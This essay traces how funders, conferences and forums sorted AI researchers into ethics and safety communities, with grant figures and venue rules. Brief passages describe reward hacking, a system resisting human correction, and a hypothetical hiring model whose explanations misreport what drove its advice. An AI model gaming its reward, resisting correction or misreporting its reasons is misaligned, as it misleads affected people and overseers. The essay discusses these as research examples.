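# How funding, venues and social pressure sorted AI researchers into ethics and safety camps

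## The two research communities and the people who worked between them

AI ethics and AI safety are two research communities that study how artificial intelligence can do harm. AI ethics centres on fairness, accountability, transparency and the present social harms of AI systems. Its researchers study who loses a job, a loan or their liberty through automated decisions, and who is responsible. AI safety centres on making advanced AI do what people intend and on preventing catastrophic outcomes, up to human extinction. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) describes how both became organised fields in the mid-2010s. Some researchers have always had questions that belong to both. Why they end up under one label or the other is disputed, and the proposed explanations include money, conferences, jobs, politics and their own convictions.

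A typical problem in AI ethics concerns COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reported that the tool made errors about equally often for black and white defendants, but wrongly marked black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. A response, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, attributed this finding to faulty statistics and argued that ProPublica had not shown COMPAS to be racially biased.

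Part of the trouble is that fairness has several definitions, which can conflict, and choosing between them takes more than statistics. Suppose that 50 of 100 people in one group go on to reoffend, and 20 of 100 in another. A tool flags 60% of the reoffenders in each group, and in each group 60% of the people it flags do reoffend. In the first group, it flags 50 people, including 20 of the 50 who would not reoffend, a false alarm rate of 40%. In the second, it flags 20 people, including 8 of the 80 who would not reoffend, a rate of 10%. A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but people who would not reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged in the first.

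AI safety's stock example, described in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), is a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because breaking it doesn't affect the reward. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but nobody can list in advance everything else in the room that matters. Penalizing any change to the surroundings also fails, because the robot would then resist changes that people make. The stakes are higher when the system runs a power grid, or when it is capable enough to stop people from correcting it.

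Neither AI ethics nor AI safety is obviously the more technical problem. Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022) reviewed the main AI ethics conference in *Four Years of FAccT* and found an outsized focus on machine learning and quantitative fairness, at the expense of policy. The communities differ more in how they explain failures. Roytburg and Miller (2025) write in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* that safety researchers often blame a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers blame a social system that encodes old inequities and spreads them at scale.

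### Where each community came from

AI ethics drew on older scholarship in applied ethics, critical theory, and science and technology studies, which examines how societies and their tools shape each other. It gained a foothold in computer science with a one-day workshop in Montreal on 12 December 2014, at the machine learning conference now called NeurIPS. *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, by the organisers Hardt and Barocas, drew on a White House review of big data, which had warned that automated decisions could discriminate unintentionally. The questions in the NeurIPS announcement included which formal fairness properties are meaningful, an issue that the COMPAS dispute raised again two years later. One attendee wrote in mathbabe's *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014) of having left a job in 2011 to study these issues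 and knowing of nobody else doing so at the time. By 2014, people from law, computer science and policy were exchanging ideas about them.

AI safety has different origins. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, begin with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2000 founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He first aimed to speed up the arrival of human-level AI, but in 2005 the institute turned to its dangers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom studied the same dangers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought them to a wide audience. An online subculture, the rationalists, grew up around Yudkowsky's writings and the forum LessWrong. Campos and Schiff add that only a minority of the people at the two institutes had a background in technical AI research.

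Two ideas from outside computer science brought this work donors and recruits. One was effective altruism, a movement that took its name in Oxford in 2011. Effective altruists try to do the most good per unit of money or effort, so they compare causes that most donors never weigh against one another. The other was longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future matter greatly, or most, in deciding what to do. Together, these ideas can make very small probabilities matter a lot. If a trillion people could live in the future, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million would save a million lives in expectation.

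People can take AI risk seriously without that calculation. In May 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, estimated in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that there was at least a 10% chance of AI as momentous as the industrial revolution within 20 years. He said he would have ranked the cause lower without a real chance on that timescale. Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, became the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety and is now called Coefficient Giving.

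*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared a month later and restated part of the worry as ordinary machine learning. Its six authors, from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, set out five problems:

- side effects, such as the broken vase
- reward hacking, where a system earns its reward by a trick (a cleaning robot switches off its camera so that it sees no mess)
- oversight of systems whose work is too costly to check often
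- safe exploration, or learning by trial without disastrous errors
- distributional shift, where a system meets conditions unlike those of its training

In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", Amodei and colleagues thought that they could discuss accidents in AI systems without invoking superintelligence, which tended to lead to speculation. They also listed fairness, privacy and transparency as urgent and promising related problems, and expected "fruitful intersection" with their own. The founding technical agenda of AI safety therefore did not treat fairness as a rival. Open Philanthropy described four of the paper's authors as friends and technical advisers, and cited the paper as a sample of the research it would be most excited to fund.

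Each community acquired its own institutions within about four years. In 2015 Elon Musk gave money to the new Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from advanced AI, and helped to found OpenAI. In 2016 Open Philanthropy paid for the launch of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley (Open Philanthropy, 2016). In January 2017 the Knight Foundation, Omidyar Network, the LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman and others created the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund, with two university centres as its first academic homes, according to Omidyar Network's *MIT Media Lab and Harvard’s Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017). The fairness workshops grew into the FAT* Conference, which first met at New York University in February 2018 and later became FAccT. A second ethics conference, AIES, began the same year. AI safety researchers never had a peer-reviewed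 conference of their own and relied on preprints, general machine learning conferences, and sites such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.

### Work that belongs to both

While these institutions were forming, the two communities' concerns clearly overlapped. A podcast host for the Future of Life Institute (2016), who had attended a series of White House events on AI, noticed that researchers often insisted that only short-term issues deserved discussion. The same researchers then described their own work, much of which concerned control, transparency and bias.

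Reward models make a good example of the overlap. Developers use them to train chatbots from human judgements. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns a score *r* for each answer such that the probability of preferring answer A to answer B is

e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

Developers then train a language model to produce answers that score highly. Only the gap between two answers' scores matters. If 70% of raters prefer answer A and 30% prefer answer B, the best-fitting gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, in A's favour. Training on that gap pushes the model towards A for every user, including those who would prefer B.

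*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested whose opinions such scores favour. Using seven openly available reward models and 493 questions from American opinion surveys, the study converted each model's scores into a distribution of opinion on each question and measured how far it was from the answers of 60 demographic groups. How well a model matched people in general depended mostly on the model. The ranking of groups by how well they matched was more consistent, with an average correlation of 0.67 between models, and the best match was with people from the American South with less formal education. The correlation was 0.91 for rankings of income groups but 0.3 for ethnic groups. Some of the models also rewarded stereotypes, and prompting them to adopt a group's outlook did not remove the bias.

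A safety researcher can treat a flawed reward as a fault in the objective, because it misstates what people want and a more capable system will pursue the misstatement more effectively. An ethics researcher can treat it as a problem of representation and ask whose opinions became the standard and who agreed to that. Both readings need the same experiment. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares 3,555 papers from the two fields and concludes that they meet most directly over value alignment, the effort to make AI systems follow human values. They sometimes clash there. Some papers use reward modelling to ask whose values a system should embody, while others deny that contested values can be combined into one target at all.

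A boundary researcher is someone whose questions, methods or co-authors belong to both communities, whether they identify with ethics, safety or neither. Raji and Dobbe did boundary work in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), where they matched three definitions from the original 2016 paper to real deployed systems and looked for aspects of each failure that the original framework missed.

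The boundary between ethics and safety shifts, so the people who worked between them are hard to count. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) points out that the International AI Safety Report of 2025 classes deliberate misuse, including disinformation, as a safety issue. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers across both fields. Some fitted neither camp, so the team dropped the two labels and asked whether people's work was mainly technical, sociotechnical, normative or about governance.

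### How a researcher ends up with one label

*Whose Safety?* (2026) describes AI safety as a community with shared commitments, shared methods and overlapping funding networks. Someone who joins for one of these tends to get the others. Sorting is the process by which researchers who work between the two communities end up with one label, one set of venues and one set of funders. It can happen in three ways to someone like a doctoral student in 2018 who plans to measure whose preferences reward models encode.

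Selection occurs when incentives determine who gets funding, a job or a hearing, but don't change what anyone believes or studies. For example, a student might apply to a safety fellowship and a fairness programme with the same proposal. If only the fellowship accepts her, she writes the thesis she had planned and becomes known as a safety researcher. If both reject her, she might leave for a software company, and the field would lose someone who could work between the two communities.

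Conversion means that an incentive leads a researcher to change topic, method or allegiance. Here the fellowship pays for work on systems that deceive their overseers, so the student drops her demographic comparisons and studies deception instead. Three years later, she sincerely thinks deception is the more important problem. Conversion need not be cynical, because people often come to believe in the work they do.

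Relabelling means changing the description of work to suit a funder, venue or employer without changing the work itself. For example, a student runs the experiments she had always planned to run. She can then use the same results to write, truthfully, that the models under-represent certain groups in a paper for an ethics conference and that the reward is misspecified in an application for a safety grant.

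All three versions of the student can have the same CV, with a safety fellowship, safety co-authors and a safety job. To tell them apart, we would need to know what she would have done otherwise. Campos and Schiff explain this way of thinking, common among effective altruists, with a researcher called Alice. The effect of her grant is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, which may be small if ten other teams are working on the same problem. A single grant can be intended to produce two kinds of sorting. With the founding grant for the Berkeley centre, Open Philanthropy hoped that more researchers would end up on safety topics "than otherwise would have", which is conversion, and that those already committed could give the subject more of their time, which is closer to selection.

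Five explanations compete for why boundary researchers sorted as they did.

- **Funders:** donors with settled views about which harms mattered paid for one kind of work, and researchers followed the money or dropped out.
- **Venues:** each community's conferences and forums rewarded its own vocabulary and methods, so that work in between found no natural readers.
- **Training and jobs:** fellowships, supervisors and employers gave young researchers a set of habits and colleagues before they had made any real choice.
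- **Politics and group loyalty:** public quarrels made it costly to be seen with the other side.
- **Conviction:** researchers disagreed from the start about which harms matter most, and the money and the venues grew up around that disagreement.

These explanations can all be partly true. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) names financial interests and competition as two of the causes of the divide, but argues that explaining it by these alone is simplistic.

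Three questions can help test the explanations. The first is how separate the two communities are, measured by who writes papers with whom. If they mix freely, there is little sorting to explain. The second is whether incentives changed researchers' choices or only selected among people who had already made up their minds. Different incentives could have led the same people to different work only if incentives could change their choices. The third is what happened to researchers who refused a single label. If funders, venues or peers pressured them to choose one, those who resisted should have lost grants, had papers rejected or had narrower careers.

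## The case that funders drew the line

In both communities, a few large donors have paid for much of the research on the harms of AI, and these donors had views about AI before anyone applied to them. According to the funding explanation, researchers came to be labeled by their donors' views. Someone who wanted to study both bias and loss of control could get a grant for one or the other, and after two or three grants had colleagues, publications and a reputation on that side only. This could happen without any donor disliking the other camp or any researcher lying in an application.

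### How a donor's beliefs reach a researcher

Funders start with a theory of what matters. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funds AI work mainly to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe. Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations formed in October 2025, is more concerned with power. Its members want to reduce AI developers' control over the technology, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025). The coalition's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) attributes public anxiety about AI to doubts about who has a say in shaping it.

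Coefficient Giving therefore has reason to judge a project by how much it would lower the chance of disaster, and Humanity AI by whether it would give the people affected more control. A study of biased hiring software would rate poorly by Coefficient Giving's standard unless its author can connect it to a larger danger, and a study of whether models deceive their overseers would rate poorly by Humanity AI's unless some community has a use for it.

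Funders turn the theory into a rule when they write a call for proposals. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, which invites founders to start new AI safety organisations. It automatically filters out submissions unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest from a platform for charitable projects. Humanity AI excludes proposals that are mainly research and do nothing to advance "community leadership and action". Neither rule mentions the other camp, but a proposal only to measure how models treat people, with no connection to catastrophe or community organisation, fails both.

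Many grants don't begin with a call for proposals. Commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum as lukeprog, Luke Muehlhauser, whose team at Coefficient Giving works on AI governance and policy, distinguishes responding to applications from "active grantmaking", in which staff identify a gap in their strategy, outline a project to fill it and recruit a founder. Active grantmaking takes much more time, and he expected his team to spend most of its new staff time on it and on strategy. A researcher has little chance to propose something unexpected to a funder who has already designed the project.

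Funders also need people to tell them which researchers are good. Campos and Schiff point out that AI safety had no established degrees or university programmes when donors arrived, so donors had to back people without the usual credentials and rely on outside experts. Experts in a young field tend to come from the circle that started it, and they can recognise promising work on deception much more easily than on, say, discrimination law. Ethics donors have their own familiar circle. Humanity AI, for example, gave its first $8 million to twelve organisations before it opened a public call.

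When a grant runs out, the funder has to decide whether it succeeded. Safety donors can't count averted extinctions the way donors who fund malaria treatment can count cases. Campos and Schiff explain that these donors instead use indirect indicators, which they choose according to their views about which developments make a catastrophe more likely. An audit that persuades a city to drop a biased tool may have achieved nothing by those indicators. Ethics donors look for other results. In *Who Controls AI?*, Siegel Family Endowment, one of the Humanity AI foundations, promises to prioritise organisations led by and accountable to affected communities. A technically excellent paper that only other engineers read would not count for much there.

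Applicants can see what funders favor and adapt. Some relabel their work, some change what they work on, and some apply elsewhere or give up. Even weak pressure could, over time, leave few researchers working on both ethics and safety. Suppose that at each two-year renewal, a researcher who does both has a 20% chance of dropping one for good. After five renewals, about a third (0.8⁵) would still be doing both. The 20% is invented, and some people do go back, but the example shows why looking at any single grant could miss the effect.

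### The safety donors

Open Philanthropy began its AI risk programme in 2016, and Campos and Schiff put its grants to the field at $330 million by 2023. It supported universities, with the new Berkeley centre an early example, and paid for conferences, fellowships, internships, new organisations and unaffiliated researchers. Campos and Schiff think the importance of this money is difficult to overstate, because it let Open Philanthropy express its "strategic preferences and ideology" through so many channels. A student could encounter the same donor's priorities in a fellowship, at a workshop and in a first job.

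Safety funding has since grown greatly. Manifund's estimates for some of the main funders are below. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors, Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit, Astralis pools money from donors in several countries, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money mainly for the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | How it finds grants |
|---|---|---|---|
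| Coefficient Giving | $409M | about $1B | Mostly its own research, with some open calls |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | No route for safety applications |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Its own research, with occasional calls |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Open applications, which part-time recommenders judge |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Mostly its own research |
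| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Calls for academic proposals |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M | No unsolicited requests |

Coefficient Giving accounts for roughly 70% of the 2025 money in Manifund's full list. It also supports other funders, which extends its influence. It gave $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes its own grants. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supplies much of Coefficient Giving's money, also funded $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. An applicant rejected by one funder can try others, but they may be funded by the same donor.

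Much of this money is also hard for outsiders to get. Macroscopic doesn't answer most proposals, and the OpenAI Foundation and Astralis don't accept proposals at all. Smaller funders such as Manifund do accept open applications. Manifund can decide within days, but it gave only about $6 million in 2025.

### The ethics donors

The main ethics donors are civil-rights funders such as the Ford, MacArthur and Open Society foundations, which came to AI through programmes on justice, rights and democracy. Software that disadvantages black defendants or disabled job applicants fell within their existing work, so they did not need to believe anything unusual about the future of AI to fund ethics research.

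Their best-known grant went to the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded in 2021 to study AI's effects on marginalised groups. Google had asked her not to publish a paper on the problems of large language models and then, in Campos and Schiff's account, pushed her to resign. DAIR raised $3.7 million in initial funding from the MacArthur, Ford, Open Society and Rockefeller foundations and the Kapor Center, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Seek to Advance A.I. for Good* (2023). Joy Buolamwini, like Gebru, had studied racial and gender bias in facial recognition. Her Algorithmic Justice League received at least $1.9 million from Ford, MacArthur, Rockefeller, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Mozilla.

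Universities got larger sums. The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative at MIT and Harvard received $26 million between 2017 and 2022 from Knight, Reid Hoffman and other donors. Its stated aim was technology that upheld fairness, human autonomy and justice. In 2023 Knight announced $30 million for an institute on ethical technology at Georgetown University.

Humanity AI brings many of these donors together. Its ten founding partners include Ford, MacArthur, Kapor, Mozilla and Omidyar Network, and it describes itself as a $500 million initiative over five years (Humanity AI, 2026). Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists the recipients of the first $8 million. DAIR, the AI Now Institute and eight other groups received $500,000 each. The remaining $3 million went to AI Civics, a project led by the research institute Data & Society that will hold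 discussions in public libraries about how communities can direct AI. Humanity AI set aside a further $10 million for its open call.

The same few names therefore recur on the ethics side too. A researcher who had impressed Ford and MacArthur could expect them to support her next project, and had little reason to learn how Open Philanthropy thought about extinction. Foundation money also let someone in Gebru's position keep working on AI without working for a large technology company.

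### Why the totals are hard to compare

If Humanity AI spent its money evenly, it would give $100 million a year. Coefficient Giving expects to give about ten times that in 2026. The two figures measure different things, so they don't mean that safety researchers are ten times as well funded.

Coefficient Giving's billion is for catastrophic risks in general, so some of it will go to dangers other than AI. Even its AI spending is hard to determine. It said in September 2026 that it had committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field, but its public database showed $324 million for its entire AI fund that year. A $160 million grant it announced in July 2026 was missing from the database. Manifund's list also counts some money more than once, when one funder gives to another.

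Humanity AI's $500 million is a pledge, and much of it may never reach a researcher. Its first grants went to groups including the Pulitzer Center, which trains journalists to cover AI, and Student Defense, which is preparing guidance for colleges. The partners were also planning grants separate from the pooled fund, according to eWeek's *Humanity AI Pledges $500M to Put People at Center of AI Revolution*. But programmes that aren't classed as AI ethics can also fund relevant work. Ford's fund for disability and technology, for example, supports work against biased algorithms.

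The fields also differ in what grants have to pay for. A sociologist on a university salary can spend years studying welfare algorithms without appearing in any grant total. An independent safety researcher may depend on a grant for rent. The gap between the fields could be larger or smaller than the totals suggest if it were measured by how many people would have to stop work without grants.

The funding explanation can hold even though ethics donors gave less than Open Philanthropy. To attract people, they only needed to offer enough for a researcher to make a career in ethics without applying to safety funders. The larger safety budgets might explain why more researchers whose work fell between the two fields moved towards safety than towards ethics, if that is what happened.

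### One audit, two applications

Suppose a researcher tests a language model as a hiring assistant. She gives it 1,000 pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, and asks whether to interview each person and why. In 80 pairs, the model's advice changes with the name. In 76 of those 80, the model's explanation cites a reason other than the name, such as a lack of experience.

The 8% measures bias, while the 95% measures something like deception, because the model's stated reason isn't what changed its advice. It would take further experiments to tell whether the model is hiding the real reason or has no access to it, but an employer who relied on the explanation would be misled either way.

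Humanity AI's open call suits the project in several ways. Hiring belongs to "labor and economy", one of the three eligible areas. The coalition's examples of technical work include evaluations centred on overlooked communities and audits of whether AI systems work as intended. The coalition also gives priority to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and her experiment can conveniently use them. She could ask for $75,000 to $1 million for up to three years.

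As it stands, though, the project is only research, which puts it out of scope. The people most affected must also define its goals. She would need a partner, perhaps an association of job seekers, that could choose which occupations to test and use the results to campaign for new rules. A US nonprofit would have to lead the application or sponsor it. She could keep the deception result, as evidence that rejected applicants can't rely on the reasons employers pass on to them.

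Project Tailwind funds new organisations, so she would have to propose an auditing group, with between $200,000 and $2 million to start. She would use names as a convenient test case, since they are a hidden influence that the experimenter can control exactly. She would argue that a model that misreports its reasons for rejecting an applicant may also misreport its reasons for a far more dangerous action, and that overseers need a way to detect this. If she wrote only about discrimination, the filter would probably remove her application.

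So far she has only relabelled the work, but the funders would have more influence over what she does next. The job seekers will probably want to know which employers use the worst model. Coefficient Giving will probably be more interested in whether stronger models conceal their reasons more often. Two years later, her data and co-authors could be quite different depending on which application succeeded, even though both began with the same 1,000 pairs of CVs. By then she would have gone from relabelling to conversion without ever deciding to change fields.

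She could win both grants and keep the project whole, but she would have to find a community partner, set up an organisation and report to two donors who want different results. A specialist has to satisfy only one donor. Some other programmes at Coefficient Giving have rules that would suit a single study better than Project Tailwind's do, so the example probably overstates the difficulty. It still shows how funders can make mixed work harder without forbidding it.

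### What the funders can say in reply

Both communities existed before most of this funding. Yudkowsky founded his institute 16 years before Open Philanthropy began its AI programme, and the first fairness workshop met about two years before the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund existed. Donors therefore can't have created these interests, and at most they made it harder for people between the two communities to continue their work.

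Funders can also defend specialisation. If ten foundations already pay for bias audits and hardly anyone pays for tests of deception, a donor who cares equally about both may do more good by funding the deception tests. Astralis, for example, describes its purpose as funding neglected work.

Donors on both sides can each assume that the other side will fund a project. A safety donor sees the hiring audit as a bias project that Ford would support, while an ethics donor sees it as a deception project that Coefficient Giving would support. Both are being sensible, but the audit gets no money. Work that combines the two subjects might therefore be more neglected than either subject alone, and donors who look for gaps only within their own subject would miss it.

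Muehlhauser warns against reading too much into the absence of a grant. A group that he and his colleagues rate highly may be short of money because it wants other donors, or because his staff haven't had time to review it. Extra spending may also do some good, but less than the same money would do elsewhere. He says the AI staff disagree a lot about which grants to recommend and have never decided by majority vote. He also posted examples of staff and grantees criticising the leading AI companies. This is good evidence against the idea that the foundation pays people to agree with it.

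Still, Muehlhauser acknowledges that donors' preferences limit what his team can support. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, indicated that it was not the right funder for some right-of-centre advocacy on AI policy, and Muehlhauser's team recommended such projects to other donors. In his view, the team was short of "available opportunities that look high-impact from an AI GCR [global catastrophic risk] perspective", not money.

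That may be true of conservative policy groups, but it helps boundary researchers less, because much of their work doesn't look high-impact from that perspective. The number of good proposals also depends partly on how much money is available, since few people will spend months designing a project they expect nobody to fund.

Some donors have funded work that spans both camps. The Future of Life Institute, which is best known for warning about extinction, made eight grants in 2025 totalling $7.08 million. Of that, $1.95 million went to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose name refers to both camps. One of the institute's founders also helped to start the Pro-Human AI Coalition, a group of more than 50 organisations that want AI to be "safe, democratized, and fair".

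Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, is a different kind of partial exception. It funds mainly academic research, and most of its AI programme is unrelated to safety. In 2025 it gave about $10 million to 27 safety projects. It now runs this work under the name "Science of Trustworthy AI", which ethics researchers could also use for their work. The programme's advisers, however, include JueYan Zhang, who runs his own safety fund. Schmidt Sciences also accepts proposals only when it has a call open, and by November 2026 it had announced no winners from that year's three safety calls.

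The Survival and Flourishing Fund has made the most deliberate attempt to bring the two subjects together. In 2024 it added two special tracks, Fairness and Freedom, each with its own recommenders. Its *Freedom and Fairness Tracks General Information* (2026) presents both values as crucial to humanity's "survival and flourishing" in the era of AI, and connects them to experts' warnings about extinction. Ford's grantees would be more likely to say that people are owed fairness whether or not it helps anyone survive.

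The Survival and Flourishing Fund's choice of judges was a serious gesture towards ethics researchers. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists Irene Solaiman, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Bálint Gyevnár as that year's Fairness recommenders. Kasirzadeh and Gyevnár are also the researchers who compared the two fields' papers. According to the fund's 2026 instructions, recommenders in all three tracks consider every application with guaranteed eligibility, so applicants don't have to choose a camp.

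The way the fund divides its money may also help mixed projects. Each recommender estimates how much good each additional dollar would do if it went to a given applicant. The donor similarly estimates the value of giving each recommender more to spend, and the fund simulates many possible divisions. Suppose one Fairness recommender thinks the hiring audit is the best proposal of the year and everyone else is indifferent. The audit would probably be rejected if the fund simply averaged scores, but under this system it could be funded, provided the donor trusts that recommender with enough money.

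In 2026 the fund attributed $8.02 million to the Fairness Track, about an eighth of the main round, and $31.22 million to the Freedom Track, where it had expected to spend only $2 million to $4 million. It consulted a panel of outside organisations about 30 to 35 disputed grants. Three of the four members it has named are safety organisations, including the Berkeley centre that Open Philanthropy helped to launch. The fund says the panel's opinions were not binding. Even so, $8 million is more than DAIR and the Algorithmic Justice League together received in the grants described above, and it came from a fund whose main concern is human survival, a kind of support that boundary researchers did not have in 2018.

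### Money from companies and governments

Technology fortunes paid for both camps. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook, Hoffman co-founded LinkedIn, and Pierre Omidyar founded eBay. The Chronicle of Philanthropy found in 2023 that technology billionaires were more likely to support work on AI's benefits, while foundations without technology money tended to focus on its dangers. Moskovitz and Elon Musk were exceptions who both gave to groups concerned with extinction.

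Some critics think that companies influence research more than any foundation does. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, told the Chronicle that the industry's dominance was "shaping the field of research." Campos and Schiff explain that only the largest companies have the data and computing power to build the leading models, so they can offer researchers very high pay and information that nobody else has. This affects anyone who wants to study those models, whether for bias or deception. Companies can also decide which findings become public, as Gebru's dispute with Google showed.

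Pressure on both communities can't by itself explain why they separated, but they responded to it differently. Many safety researchers worked inside the companies or stayed close to them. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, which critics say helped it speed up dangerous technology. Defenders answer that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have bought some influence over safety. Campos and Schiff compare these close ties to friendships between environmental activists and oil executives, and warn that they may discourage funders from supporting work that the companies would find too hostile. DAIR's founders, by contrast, wanted an institute free from big technology companies' influence. Researchers had a reason to join the safety community if they needed inside access, or the ethics community if they wanted to criticise the companies in public.

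Safety funders have taken some steps to limit the conflict of interest. Astralis accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient Giving announced in October 2026 that it would by default donate its stakes in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that its policy grants would not affect its own wealth.

Companies also spend money in the name of ethics, though often to help people use their products. In 2023 Salesforce promised $2 million to education, workforce and climate groups for the "equitable and ethical use of trusted A.I." The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, is giving $50 million to 163 community nonprofits, more than six times Humanity AI's first round (*Supporting Communities*, 2026). The recipients may use any company's tools or none, but the grants are meant to explore how AI can strengthen their work, so an ethics researcher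 who wants to investigate harm would find little for her in the programme. Humanity AI, by contrast, excludes projects that mainly promote AI adoption.

Companies and governments now fund safety research together. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has more than £27 million from backers including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Schmidt Sciences. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised British researchers computing power for work on the safety and security of AI agents, which it valued at $250 million over five years. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, which offers universities awards of about $1.5 million for a year's research on interpretability, control, robustness and assurance.

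A boundary researcher can apply to AI Forge without a theory of extinction or of justice. The hiring audit might qualify as assurance, and the half of it that deals with deception might qualify as interpretability. The association of job seekers would be harder to fit in, because these programmes pay for technical results. Such public money could keep some researchers out of both donors' camps, but it would pull them towards computer science and away from the people the models affect.

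## The case that conferences and forums drew the line

AI ethics researchers find many of their readers at two peer-reviewed conferences, FAccT and AIES. AI safety researchers find many of theirs on LessWrong, a public forum, and on the Alignment Forum, its more selective offshoot. According to the venue explanation, researchers gradually join the camp they write for. They cite authors its readers know, learn what evidence those readers accept, and meet their next co-authors among them. After a few years, they would struggle to publish in the other camp's venues.

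The explanation can work without donors. A professor with a permanent salary and no grants still has to decide where to send each paper.

### Who gets in, and who decides

FAccT takes submissions from any field, and its 2027 call for papers lists some AI safety topics, such as "sociotechnical approaches to AI safety" and "value alignment and human feedback". But the conference excludes work that doesn't engage deeply with the social side of computing, and work "focused on purely hypothetical concerns".

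The Alignment Forum officially launched in October 2018, according to the EA Forum, eight months after the first meeting of what became FAccT. Its founders thought that a website with immediate publication and ratings from readers would serve the young field better than journals or conferences. They explain this in the site's answers to common questions, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*

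| | FAccT | Alignment Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Who may submit | Anyone | Members directly, others through a queue or LessWrong |
| Who judges | Three anonymous reviewers and an area chair | Members and administrators, then readers' votes |
| What counts | Research on computing and society, by the standards of its own discipline | Anything a researcher would raise with a colleague in the lab |
| Time to a decision | 20 weeks for the 2027 conference | None for members, about three days for others |
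| Academic credit | Proceedings that computer scientists rank with journals | Little or none |
| Who runs it | The ACM, a professional society | The LessWrong team, with a board that includes people from alignment organisations |

FAccT's scope is the main obstacle for researchers who work across ethics and safety. Much safety work concerns failures that haven't happened yet, so a paper has to connect them to systems in use or to the people those systems affect. If a current model deceives its overseer in a laboratory test, the failure isn't purely hypothetical, but a reviewer could still reject the paper for having too little to do with society.

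The Alignment Forum has no such rule, but few people can post there directly. In 2021 it had 50 to 100 members, from organisations such as MIRI, DeepMind, OpenAI and Open Philanthropy and their collaborators. Membership requires "significant trust", and working on alignment professionally isn't enough, "even if you are doing really great work". Several members usually have to be excited about someone's posts first. The stated reason is that any member can promote other people's posts, so a new member is closer to a new editor than a new author.

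That reason is sensible, but it makes admission depend on the opinion of people already inside. The AI Alignment Forum refused membership to a researcher who had co-written summaries of 70 papers on interpretability, the study of how models work internally. *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* describes this as "a long and opaque process". Non-members can still submit work, which appears on LessWrong immediately while the forum decides whether to accept it.

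Both venues also tend to draw their judges from their own authors. FAccT requires every author to sign up to review and matches papers to reviewers based partly on the reviewers' publications. On the Alignment Forum, members decide whose work deserves promotion. Someone who combines the two subjects will therefore often face judges who know only one of them. FAccT (2025) acknowledged in announcing its 2026 call that interdisciplinary work can be difficult to place.

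The conference is neither tiny nor closed. *Reflections on the FAccT 2026 Review Process* (2026) reports that it received 985 submissions in 2026 and accepted 325. The largest group of accepted papers, 115, was about evaluations, which safety researchers also work on. Of the accepted papers, 216 had first gone back for revision. A safety researcher whose way of arguing is unfamiliar to reviewers now has a chance to fix a paper that they would once have rejected.

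Where researchers publish also affects which jobs they can get. Academic employers recognise a FAccT paper on a CV, and UT Austin School of Information (2026) advertised its staff's and students' papers at FAccT, which it called the leading interdisciplinary venue on the social impacts of algorithms. A computer science hiring committee would find ten forum posts much harder to value. Safety organisations may value them more, because posts make their author known. Alex Altair, an independent safety researcher who had been choosing people for a new team, told Transformer for its article *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that hiring someone he already knew was "just so much easier" than vetting a stranger.

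AIES resembles FAccT in most of these respects. Two professional societies, the AAAI and the ACM, run it, and it reviews papers and publishes proceedings. It has also accepted safety research, including a 2019 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield arguing that aligning an AI system is like writing a contract that can't cover every eventuality. This kind of theoretical work had an ethics venue available from the start.

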